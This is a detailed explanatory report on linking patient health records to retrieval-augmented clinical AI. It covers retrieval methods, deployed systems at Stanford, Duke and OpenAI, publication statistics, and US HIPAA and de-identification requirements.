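# Connecting electronic health records to retrieval-augmented clinical AI: privacy, data-sharing and governance barriers

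## What it means to connect a patient record to a retrieval system

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital chart that a care provider keeps on a patient. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes an answer from them. A record-connected system is a RAG system that can retrieve from real patients' charts as well as from general medical sources. A doctor can ask it when a patient last had a heart scan and what the scan showed, and read an answer drawn from the chart.

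Medical RAG began with published material. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies from 2020 to early 2025 and named the web, PubMed (a database of biomedical papers) and the Unified Medical Language System (a vocabulary of medical terms) as the major data sources. Hospitals have since begun using patient records. As of December 2026, Stanford and Duke both run systems that read live charts, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to Epic, the EHR software that many large American hospitals use.

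A tool can be built into the EHR without retrieving anything from it. HLTH's *Mount Sinai and OpenEvidence Integrate AI Clinical Decision Support into Epic EHR* (2026) describes a medical search engine that clinicians open within Epic, but its answers draw only on peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines.

### What a chart holds

Part of the chart is structured data, which records diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and procedures, each with a date. In *EHR-RAG*, Cao, Chen and Guo (2026) write each entry as a triple $(c, v, \tau)$ of a clinical concept, its value and the time of the event, such as "haemoglobin, 9.1, 3 March". In the hospital dataset they used for testing, a patient's record often spans decades and contains thousands of these events.

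Much of the rest of the record is free text. Progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports contain details that don't fit in the fields, such as why a doctor stopped a drug or which diagnosis the team considered and dropped. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) describes records as long, noisy and often redundant. The notes alone can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

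Patient records can also contain scans, faxes and photographs of paper. Ordinary text extraction gets nothing from these, so a system that searches only text will miss a referral letter that arrived by fax. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) had a language model read such pages as images at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. They instructed it to distinguish printed text, handwriting, tick boxes and blank fields, and not to guess at unclear numbers. They have not yet connected the platform to the record itself, so staff give it exported files.

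### From question to answer

A basic RAG system prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into passages, uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and stores the passages and embeddings in a searchable index. *Unlocking electronic health records* describes a research system for answering questions about individual patients. The system splits discharge summaries and radiology reports by section heading and paragraph, and turns each passage into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

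When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the system looks for the passages whose embeddings lie closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question $A$ and a passage $B$,

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

which reaches 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The top few passages go forward.

Besides embeddings, *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes keyword indexes and hybrids that use both. A keyword index links each term to the passages that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. Keywords matter in a chart because drug names need exact matches. Numbers are a harder problem because, as Cao and colleagues point out, embeddings capture similarity of meaning but are insensitive to exact values. "Potassium 3.1" and "potassium 6.1" may have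 nearly the same embedding, although they call for opposite treatment. *EHR-RAG* therefore handles numbers separately, by searching the names of the tests and then pulling the most recent results for each test it selects.

For text, *EHR-RAG* scores a passage on its date as well as its meaning:

$$s = \alpha\, s_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{time}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and $s_{\text{time}}$ is high for passages near the start of the record or near the present and low in between, on the reasoning that the onset of an illness can matter as much as recent events. Passages from the middle of the record therefore need a stronger match in meaning to be retrieved.

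The system then combines the question, the retrieved passages and instructions on how to answer into a prompt, the full text sent to the model. The model writes its answer, ideally with citations. Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system, gives each claim a clickable citation that opens the source note or data point (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

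Citations let a reader check an answer's claims against their sources, but they don't help the reader notice what the answer leaves out. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) attributes such omissions either to the search failing to return the passage or to the model receiving it and leaving it out. All eight clinicians Roberts had interviewed in a continuing study raised invented content as a worry, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. Nobody has measured at scale how often omissions affect care.

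Roberts and colleagues argue for searching a patient's chart rather than giving the model all of it, because the whole chart often won't fit and, even when it does, it adds cost, delay and a great deal of irrelevant text. At Duke, a Scout task over a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, against $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke has since replaced the all-time option with a two-year window, which saves money but excludes anything recorded three years ago and never repeated.

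Newer systems search more than once. Scout runs several rounds of retrieval per task. On the Hokkaido platform, the model browses a tree of files, searches for strings and runs calculations instead of using embeddings. Enda and colleagues tested this approach on 180 questions about hospital manuals, fee schedules and guidelines rather than patient charts. It answered 97.2% correctly, compared with 81.3% for a single fixed search that returned ten passages. The gap came from questions that required filtering or counting. Questions about charts can require this too, such as how many admissions or courses of steroids a patient has had.

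### Four ways a record can enter

The privacy effects of a connection depend on the route the record takes and the purpose it is used for. Primary use is caring for the patient the record describes, and secondary use is anything else, such as research, product development or policy.

| Route | What moves | Where copies can remain | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician types or pastes details into the question | Whatever the clinician selects | Conversation history, logs | Primary, if the question concerns that patient's care |
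| The system fetches one patient's chart live | The parts of one chart that the user may see and the settings include | Caches, prompts, answers, logs | Usually primary; secondary if the question serves research |
| The hospital builds a standing index of its charts | Every chart in the collection, before anyone asks | The index itself, plus prompts, answers and logs | Either, depending on who searches and why |
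| The system searches many patients' records for similar cases | Other patients' histories, into this patient's prompt | The case index, plus prompts, answers and logs | Primary for the patient under care, not for the patients in the index |

A clinician can **type or paste** patient details into the system. Stanford began with this route in January 2024, when it launched SecureGPT, a web application that let staff use language models on patient information inside the organisation's own secure cloud. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that users had to copy and paste chart text, which limited the tool's use for long histories. With this route the clinician retrieves the details from the chart, and the system may then use them as a query to search guidelines. That search can send the details further than the clinician expects.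 *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that computes its embeddings through OpenAI's online service, so the patient's description goes to an outside company at the search step, before the system generates any text.

Stanford's next system, ChatEHR, reads the patient record directly. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) reports that the team started with a reporting database that updated nightly, but found that clinicians needed current data and settled on FHIR, the standard interface through which software requests items from a health record. The clinician picks data sources and a time range, and ChatEHR loads that part of the record into the context window, splitting it into pieces processed in parallel if it is too long. The service also caches frequently requested data.

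OpenAI's Epic connection uses the same approach in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* lists notes, medications, conditions, encounters and laboratory results among the data the plugin can fetch. The plugin cannot write to the record. Each user signs in with their own Epic account and sees only the charts that account can open. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports that users can either pull chart data into ChatGPT or open ChatGPT from inside the chart. Patients can also connect their own records by signing in to their provider and giving consent, as OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains.

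Most, but not all, live fetching is for the care of the patient whose record is open. When Yeh and colleagues had a language model classify 80,465 Scout tasks by purpose, it labeled 92.5% as direct clinical care and 2.1% as research or registry work. The same button can start either kind of task, so approval of the software does not by itself determine which uses are proper.

A hospital can copy its charts into a standing index in advance, as in *Unlocking electronic health records*. Searches are then fast, and the system can find a passage by meaning without rereading the whole chart. But the index also holds records of patients no one has asked about, and it becomes outdated whenever someone corrects or adds to the original chart. The system must also keep patients' records separate. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) tags every passage with a patient identifier and limits each search to passages with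 exactly matching identifiers. If a tag is wrong, one patient's history can appear in an answer about another. *Medi-Gemma* computes its embeddings on a local machine, so the text does not go to an outside service at that step.

**The last route is to search for similar patients.** *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a system that embeds historical records, finds those most like the current patient's, and gives the model those cases and the treatments the patients received. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, a German system for blood cancers. HemaGuide stores about 2,000 tumour-board discussions (meetings where specialists agree on a treatment) from 2024 and 2025, and searches them when a case is too complicated for the guidelines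 alone. If no past case is similar enough, it notifies the user and the model answers without precedents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar project at Boston Children's Hospital.

Searching other patients' records to help treat one patient blurs the distinction between primary and secondary use. The search is part of that patient's care, but the other patients gain nothing from it and may not know about it. For them, the use is not primary in the ordinary sense of the word, even though nobody is doing research. Privacy laws draw the line in their own ways, so a hospital cannot assume that permission to look up one patient's chart covers a search across thousands of charts.

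### Why retrieval is not training, and why it still makes copies

Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reflect the training text. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the model with text for a single request. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) notes that retrieval generally takes less computing than fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and makes updates easier. A hospital can correct a passage in an index and the next search will find the corrected version, but it has no comparably simple way to remove a fact from a model's weights. It can also change models without moving the records, as Stanford does when it routes requests among several.

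Even if a model does not train on patient data, copies of that data can accumulate elsewhere. Scout kept no memory between tasks during the study period, but Duke logged every task with its user, patient record, response and citations. Duke also sent the prompts and responses to a separate store for protected health information (PHI), the identifiable data that the US privacy law HIPAA covers. Over eleven months, those tasks involved 37,002 patients' records. A retrieval index is also a copy, since it normally holds the passages alongside their embeddings. Yang and colleagues warn that carefully designed prompts can extract sensitive information from it.

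Hospitals have good reasons to keep the logs. Duke used its logs to identify which users a defect might have affected. But logs of questions asked for one patient's care can also be put to secondary uses. Scout's users acknowledge that Duke may use the logs for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, and Stanford researchers study anonymised logs from ChatEHR. A hospital negotiating with a vendor should ask how long prompts, caches and logs are kept, who can read them, and whether anyone trains models on them.

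### Six questions, in order

Anyone connecting a record to a retrieval system has to answer these:

1. **May we?** The law has to permit this use of these records, and the answer can differ between care and research.
2. **Can we get it?** A patient's history may sit in several institutions, in formats that do not match.
3. **Will it leak?** Every prompt, index and log is a place where information can reach the wrong person.
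4. **Who approves?** Someone in the hospital has to decide who gets access, under what settings, and who answers for errors.
5. **Does it help?** A chart in the prompt may improve the answer for that patient, or change nothing, or mislead.
6. **What may we say?** Claims about the finished system should go no further than the evidence.

The order is more logical than chronological. Duke ran a randomised trial of Scout from September to December 2025, under a research protocol and with written consent from participating clinicians. During the trial, Duke also gave 213 staff access to Scout outside it through a limited launch. Duke's formal security review began only in January 2026, and access across the health system opened in July.

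## How often patient records are connected, in research and in practice

About one in seven medical RAG studies published up to mid-2025 retrieved information from electronic health records. Since then, Stanford and Duke have opened record-connected systems to thousands of clinicians, and OpenAI has begun selling record connections to hospitals and offering them to patients. The one-in-seven figure mostly covers the years before these systems existed, so it is a poor guide to what hospitals do now.

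### What the largest review counted

The one-in-seven figure comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review, which maps what a field has done without pooling the results. The reviewers searched four databases for work published from 2017 to 1 July 2025, found 3,980 entries and kept 251 studies. Each study had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, build a RAG system for a medical purpose and explain how it worked.

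Of the 251 studies, 229 stated whether their data were public or private. Of those, 184 (80.3%) used public data, 36 (15.7%) used private data and 9 (3.9%) used both, so 45, just under a fifth, retrieved from at least some private data. The other 22 studies could not change this share much. Across all 251, it would be 18% if none of the 22 had used private data and 27% if all of them had.

In a second count, by document type, 90 studies used biomedical papers, 68 used clinical guidelines, 39 used online information and 34 used EHRs. Textbooks, knowledge graphs (databases of linked medical facts) and self-collected material were each used in about 30. The counts for all types add up to 331 because many of the 251 studies used more than one type. The share of studies using EHRs is therefore 34 out of 251, or 13.5%. The true share may be slightly higher, since some studies did not report their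 document types.

Of the 251 studies, 24 (9.6%) addressed safety and seven (2.8%) examined bias, mostly by asking a few experts to rate the output. The reviewers calculated both percentages from all 251 studies, counting those that never mentioned a topic as not having examined it.

These counts are from the November 2025 preprint. The journal version, *Retrieval-augmented generation in medicine* (Yang, 2026), was published online in *Cell Reports Medicine* on 20 July 2026. Its abstract reports the same pattern of mostly public data and limited private data, but gives no figures.

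### What the count cannot show

The counts of 45 private-data studies and 34 EHR studies measure different things. A hospital's internal treatment protocols are private but contain no patient data, and some patient records are available to researchers in general. The best known are the MIMIC collections from a Boston hospital, which curators de-identified by removing or altering the details that point to a person. Amugongo and colleagues list a MIMIC set of chest X-rays and radiology reports among the standard retrieval datasets. A team that uses such a set has shown that its software can handle clinical text, but it has not had to obtain a live feed, check who may open which chart, or keep up with a record that changes during the day.

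Some studies of real patient records also have little to do with treating the patient. Amugongo and colleagues describe one in which Thompson and colleagues retrieved snippets from patients' records so that a model could identify who had pulmonary hypertension. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for rules written by expert physicians. Identifying patients this way usually serves research, but the study counts as EHR retrieval just as a bedside tool would.

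The review also misses unpublished systems, probably including much of what vendors sell. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the databases they searched cover AI conferences poorly. They also built their search terms around "RAG", a word that a hospital may never use if it loads most of a chart into the model's context window.

Publication also lags behind use. Stanford began piloting ChatEHR in January 2025, and its report appeared in February 2026. Duke started its trial of Scout in September 2025 and published its deployment figures in November 2026. A search that ended in July 2025 could not have found either report.

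### What other reviews found

No other review here gives a count directly comparable to the 34. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists health records as a source alongside scientific literature, guidelines and genomic databases. The list shows that researchers use health records but not how often, so a rare source can look as common as the others.

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, a review of 67 studies, including preprints, found by a search to 31 May 2025. They scored each study against a checklist of what a medical AI paper should report. On average, the studies supplied 89% of the expected detail on how the model was evaluated, but under 7% of the detail on patient demographics. The reviewers attributed the lack of demographic detail to the number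 of proofs of concept, which often involved no real patient data. Twelve of the 67 studies tried to address ethical questions.

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has the most recent search, which ran to 14 May 2026. Of its 157 studies, 140 (89.2%) tested their systems only offline, away from working clinicians. The other 17 reported some evaluation in a clinical workflow, in a prospective study or after deployment. A guideline search tool can be tested in a workflow without reading patient records, so these figures don't measure how many systems were connected to records. But they suggest that most of the published work was still limited to offline testing well into 2026.

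That review found formal safety evaluation in 28.7% of studies, three times the share in Yang and colleagues' review. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because the reviewers included only studies that reported an evaluation and used safety terms in their search, so they were bound to find a higher share. The reviews also cover overlapping years and probably many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had sampled the field independently.

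### Why so few studies use records

Yang and colleagues name three causes: strict privacy requirements, a lack of robust ways for institutions to collaborate, and complex implementation. The Decoder's *Five major obstacles are holding back RAG systems in healthcare* reports on another review, which cites technical, regulatory and infrastructure hurdles. These explanations are plausible, but Yang and colleagues counted data sources, not obstacles, so their numbers would be the same if researchers had never asked for records.

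One reason not to ask hospitals for patient records is that public benchmarks are convenient, since they come with questions, answers and a scoring method. MIRAGE, which Amugongo and colleagues describe, combines five existing sets of multiple-choice medical questions, so a computer can mark the results. In one evaluation of this kind, adding retrieved text raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0%. A team can produce a publishable result like that without a hospital's permission. Of the 17 datasets in Amugongo and colleagues' table, only the two built from MIMIC chest X-ray data clearly contain hospital records. Most of the others contain exam questions, research literature or online consultations.

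The field's evaluation practices fit this explanation. Of the 235 studies in Yang and colleagues' review that reported how they evaluated their systems, 112 used only automated scoring. But researchers who couldn't access hospital data because of privacy rules would turn to the same benchmarks, so the pattern is consistent with either cause.

Some studies also left out patient records because the problems they addressed did not require them. Much of the interest in medical RAG began with two faults of language models, outdated knowledge and invented facts, and the natural remedy for both is to retrieve guidelines and papers. Medical question answering is the most common application in Yang and colleagues' review.

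The cost of running the models looks like a weaker explanation. Yeh and colleagues estimate that the median model cost of a Scout task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in early August, and to $0.09 in the 30 days ending 23 September. Shah and colleagues put Stanford's model bill for the ChatEHR chat interface at about $1,500 a month. Prices were higher when most of the reviewed studies were under way, so cost may have mattered more then.

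Staff are probably the larger expense. Stanford took from April 2023 to September 2025 to get from a first sandbox to a system-wide release. Its data scientists work in the hospital's IT organisation and have direct access to the staff who run network security and connect software to the EHR. Duke's tool was also built in-house, by an institute that combined two earlier projects. Most academic groups working on retrieval have nothing comparable. This supports Yang and colleagues' point about complex implementation, though two successful hospitals aren't enough to establish what stopped the others.

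Record companies' control over their software could also reduce the number of independent AI systems that reach the literature, because hospitals have less reason to build or buy a separate AI feature if the vendor supplies one. In Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’*, an executive whose health system is moving from Oracle Health to Epic says that with Epic's built-in tools "you don't really need as many third-party applications", though this is one satisfied customer's view of the product. This effect would explain a shortage of papers better than it would explain a shortage of connected records. Duke also managed to put its own tool inside Epic.

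Fear of liability is harder to assess. In a multi-institution survey that Shah and colleagues cite, physicians considered institutionally approved access necessary, and 94% thought safe use required training. This suggests that clinicians want their employer's backing, but the survey did not cover whether legal risk had stopped a project. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice that he says delayed his care for a blood clot in the lung. The advice dates from 2025, before ChatGPT offered record connections, and the suit came too late to have influenced the studies in the review.

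Hospital experience counts against only one of the explanations, a lack of interest among clinicians. Stanford's pilot of ChatEHR started with 15 users, and word of mouth produced a waiting list. At Duke, an average of 2.9 people a day tried Scout for the first time before it opened across the health system, compared with 61 a day in the 29 days after. Part of that increase came from opening the tool to 8,306 accounts and dropping the requirement to join a research study, so easier access within Epic doesn't explain all of it. Clinicians first had to take a short course, and 77.9% of the care practitioners who completed it went on to use the tool.

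To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to survey teams that wanted patient records but failed to get them, and ask why they failed, rather than count published studies.

### Systems in use, 2025 to 2026

Most of what is known about deployed systems comes from the organisations that run them. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page has the latest figures for Stanford, and the study by Yeh and colleagues has the latest for Duke. OpenAI described its patient product in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), and its hospital product in its announcement of 1 September.

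| System | Who can use it | What it can read | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, Stanford | About 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, from 9 September 2025 | Notes, orders, medicines, laboratory results and reports, including records from other institutions | More than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026 |
| Scout, Duke | Trial and early-access groups from September 2025; 8,306 eligible accounts from 9 July 2026 | Notes, laboratory results, medicines, pathology and imaging notes, including records from other institutions | 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks by 6 August 2026 |
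| Health in ChatGPT | A waitlisted group from January 2026; US adults with a ChatGPT account from 23 July | Records from supported US hospital systems, One Medical and Function Health, plus Apple Health data | The launch announcement gives no number of connected records |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare with Epic | Organisations with a qualifying workspace, from 1 September 2026 | Notes, laboratory results, medicines and specialist documentation | Pilot at UCSF; the announcement gives no number of users |

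The two hospitals' numbers are not directly comparable because a Scout task is a single instruction about one chart, while a ChatEHR session can contain several questions. Shah and colleagues also use the term "routine users" loosely. They apply it to 1,075 people after the first three months, but about 100 used the chat interface on a given day, and 729 had used it for more than two weeks. By Shah Lab's count, 60% of ChatEHR's use bypasses the chat interface and runs through automated connections, such as a process that screens 600 charts to find the 10 to 40 patients who may qualify for inpatient hospice care.

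Yeh and colleagues give a better picture of how many users return. Of the Scout users they could follow, 59.8% used it again in the month after their first and 45.9% were using it in the sixth month. The later figure is based on 342 early users, who joined through the research study and were probably keener than average. Use was also uneven, with the most intensive fifth of users running 59% of all tasks. The trade magazine 24x7 reports even more concentrated use of one health system's general language-model tools, where 5% of users accounted for half of the conversations. A large number of accounts can therefore consist of a small group who depend on the tool and many others who have tried it once or twice.

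Stanford and Duke are the best-documented examples of record-connected AI. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) also cites an AI agent for Epic at CHOP, the children's hospital in Philadelphia, and a pilot at UCSF of BRIM, a tool for extracting data from charts. All four are large academic centres. Small hospitals seldom have the staff to build such tools, so they will probably get record-connected AI from a vendor.

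The record companies started with narrower uses of AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft’s AI integration* describes an early tool, piloted by UC San Diego Health, UW Health and Stanford, that drafts replies to patients' messages. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that Epic is developing a medical model, with data from 16 billion patient encounters used for training rather than retrieval. The data come from Cosmos, a research platform that nearly two-thirds of Epic's healthcare customers have joined.

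OpenAI's January launch for patients was limited to a small group of early users from a waitlist, and medical records could be connected only in the United States, through a company called b.well. Anthropic followed that month by letting people connect their records to its Claude models through HealthEx, which gathers a patient's records with their consent. In July, OpenAI opened its feature to US adults generally, on both free and paid plans. The records can come from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare.

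OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. This figure covers general health questions, nearly all of which could be asked without a connected record. In the January version, connected records stayed inside a separate Health area of the app. Among early testers with access to that area, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, and so without the connected record. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use connected information in any conversation, with the user's permission. The number of people who have since connected a record, and how many of their answers draw on it, would be a better measure of reach than the weekly total.

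The Epic connection is the newest of these products and has the least evidence of use. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians* overstates who can connect. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a product for individual doctors, and OpenAI states that the Epic connection is not available for individual accounts. An organisation has to activate it.

OpenAI names seven healthcare launch partners, including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering, but identifies only UCSF Health as a pilot partner for the record connection. UCSF and OpenAI have developed a tool called ChartGPT for asking everyday questions about a patient's chart, and UCSF says its pilot tests whether the tool makes chart review faster and easier.

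## Getting legal permission in the United States

A US hospital can usually let a record-connected system read a patient's chart for that patient's care without asking the patient to sign anything. The hospital needs a contract with any outside company that handles the chart, and a separate legal basis before the data can be used for research or building products. Patients can also send their records to an app themselves. The app's copy then usually falls outside the main health privacy law and is protected by consumer law instead.

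The main law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes its regulations, and the department's Office for Civil Rights enforces them. The Privacy Rule governs who may use and disclose protected health information (PHI), and the Security Rule sets requirements for protecting it in electronic form.

### Who holds the record

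HIPAA applies to certain holders of health information, wherever the information came from. "Covered entities" are health plans, the clearinghouses that process billing data, and providers that bill electronically, which include nearly every hospital. "Business associates" are companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity, such as an AI company that receives charts to answer a hospital's questions or a cloud company that stores the index. Under HHS guidance, a company that stores only encrypted PHI and has no key is also a business associate.

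HIPAA does not cover most other holders of health data, so the same discharge summary can be PHI in a hospital's index and ordinary consumer data in an app on the patient's phone.

A doctor who pastes chart text into a personal chatbot account violates HIPAA because the chatbot company has no business associate agreement (BAA) with the hospital. This is true even though the doctor's purpose, treating a patient, may be lawful. Stanford's SecureGPT gave staff a safer place to paste such text.

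### What the record is for

When a covered entity holds the record, most of the remaining legal requirements depend on the purpose for which the record will be used. A HIPAA authorisation is a signed form that names the information, the recipient, the purpose and an end date. The minimum-necessary rule limits PHI to what the purpose reasonably requires.

| Purpose | Patient's authorisation | Minimum-necessary rule | Contract |
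|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Not needed | Exempts disclosures to a treating provider; covers use inside the hospital | BAA with any vendor that handles the PHI |
| Operations, such as quality review | Not needed | Applies | BAA that covers these tasks |
| Research | Needed, unless a board waives it or the data qualify for another exception | Applies, unless the patient signed an authorisation | Data use agreement for a limited data set |
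| A vendor's own product development | Needed, unless the data are de-identified | Does not apply to authorised uses or de-identified data | BAA must say whether the vendor may de-identify the data |

**Treatment** covers providing, coordinating and managing care, including consultations between providers. A cardiologist who asks a system about a patient they are treating is well within this definition. HHS guidance also allows a provider to use one patient's information to treat another, so hospitals could argue that it covers searching similar past cases. However, the guidance describes one doctor passing information to another, which is very different from software searching thousands of charts.

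The treatment exemption from the minimum-necessary rule covers only disclosures to a provider, and requests by a provider, for treatment. When a hospital's own staff use its records, the hospital still has to decide which roles need which information. It can give treating clinicians the whole chart, but its policy has to justify doing so. A software vendor is not a provider, so on a cautious reading, the rule also limits what the hospital sends to the vendor. A limited window of records, such as Scout's two years, is easier to defend under the rule than a patient's whole history.

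A standing index is harder to justify than a live fetch because it includes charts that nobody has asked about. HIPAA doesn't forbid a standing index, but the hospital needs a reason the tool needs the full collection, and access controls that limit each search to charts the user is allowed to see.

Health care operations are the activities that keep a hospital running, such as quality assessment, staff training and audits. Stanford's automated screening for hospice patients could arguably count as either operations or treatment, because it helps the patients it identifies but mostly reads the charts of people whose care will not change. Neither classification requires patient authorisation. If Stanford classes the screening as operations, the minimum-necessary rule clearly applies, and the screening should read only the parts of each chart relevant to hospice care.

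The line between operations and research matters more. A quality project becomes research when its main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that reads its AI logs to find out why the tool missed a scan is doing operations. If it wants to publish how often such tools miss scans, it is probably doing research, even with the same logs and staff.

For research, the hospital can ask each patient for authorisation, but this is rarely practical with thousands of old charts. Researchers therefore usually ask an institutional review board (an ethics committee) or a privacy board to waive this requirement. The board must find that the study poses minimal risk to privacy, has a plan to protect and eventually destroy the identifiers, and could not practicably be done without the waiver or without PHI. Researchers can also look through records to prepare a study, such as by counting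 eligible patients, provided they don't remove any PHI. Federal rules on research with human subjects may separately require consent.

A vendor that wants to use a hospital's PHI to improve a product for all its customers has the weakest legal position. A BAA generally cannot permit a use that HIPAA would forbid to the hospital, but it can let the vendor use PHI for the vendor's own "management and administration", a phrase the regulations do not define. A vendor may read it to include product improvement, so a hospital that objects should prohibit that use in the contract. If the hospital receives payment for the PHI, HIPAA usually treats the deal as a sale and requires each patient's authorisation.

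### What the vendor's contract must cover

A BAA must state what the vendor may do with PHI and prohibit everything else. The vendor must follow the Security Rule and report breaches and other unauthorised uses. It must also help the hospital respond when patients ask to see or correct their records, and give HHS access to its own records if the department investigates.

The vendor has to bind its subcontractors to the same limits. This requirement matters in a RAG product because different companies may supply the interface, embedding model, language model and cloud storage. If the product computes its embeddings through an outside service, the vendor needs its own agreement with that service.

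When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. If not, the vendor must keep protecting the data and use them only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. A vendor can feasibly delete PHI from an index but not from the weights of a trained model, so the hospital should settle whether the vendor may train models on PHI before signing the contract.

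In January 2025, HHS proposed an overhaul of the Security Rule behind these contracts. It would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory in most cases, require an inventory of the technology that handles electronic PHI, and have hospitals obtain yearly written confirmation of their vendors' safeguards. HHS has not finalised the proposal, so the existing rule still applies. Thompson Coburn's *Update on Amendments to HIPAA Privacy and Security Rules* (2026), a law firm's note of 13 July, reports a postponement of at least a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) gives the new target as July 2027, and the firm suspects that HHS will finalise only the less controversial proposals. A hospital that signs a long contract now should probably require the vendor to meet whatever HHS adopts.

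### Removing identity from the record

HIPAA stops applying to health information once a hospital has de-identified it properly. There are two ways to do this.

Under **Safe Harbor**, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if that area has more than 20,000 people
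- dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan and account numbers
- certificate and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

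The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

Under **Expert Determination**, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information the recipients could reasonably combine with it. An expert can approve details that Safe Harbor forbids. However, HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small", so two experts may reach different conclusions about the same data.

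To create a limited data set, the hospital removes names, record numbers and most other direct identifiers, but it can keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The result is still PHI. The hospital may release it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient has to sign a data use agreement that forbids identifying or contacting the patients.

These rules are easier to apply to tables, where a program can delete the name and record number columns, than to notes, where those details can appear anywhere and a person can be recognisable without being named. An invented note might read, "Fell on 3 March outside the bakery she owns. Daughter, a nurse on our fourth floor, says she has been confused since the mayor's funeral." It contains no name, telephone number or record number, but Safe Harbor still requires the hospital to remove the date, and the bakery, the daughter's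 job and the funeral could together identify the woman in a small town. Making a limited data set from notes is no easier, because someone still has to find the names.

De-identification can also remove dates that retrieval depends on. Safe Harbor reduces dates to the year, so an entry such as "haemoglobin, 9.1, 3 March" would lose its day and month. A system could no longer put two results from the same year in order, or tell whether a drug was given before or after a bleed in the same year. Expert Determination can allow the hospital to shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them.

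De-identification makes little sense in the care of a known patient, because the clinician needs to know whose chart it is. It is more useful for an index of similar past cases, where the system needs the illness, treatment and outcome but rarely the name.

### Records with stricter rules

Some parts of a chart need more permission than the rest. Federal regulations (42 CFR Part 2) protect records from federally assisted programmes that specialise in treating addiction. A letter from a methadone clinic is usually covered, but an emergency doctor's remark that a patient drinks heavily usually isn't, because a general hospital falls under Part 2 only where it has a specialised unit or staff for addiction treatment.

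A Part 2 programme normally needs the patient's written consent before it shares a record for treatment elsewhere, except in a medical emergency. HHS loosened the rules in February 2024. Patients can now sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and operations, and a hospital that receives records under that consent can generally use and share them as HIPAA allows. Nobody may use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without the patient's specific consent or a court order. According to HIPAA Journal, the new rule took effect on 16 April 2024, with compliance required by 16 February 2026.

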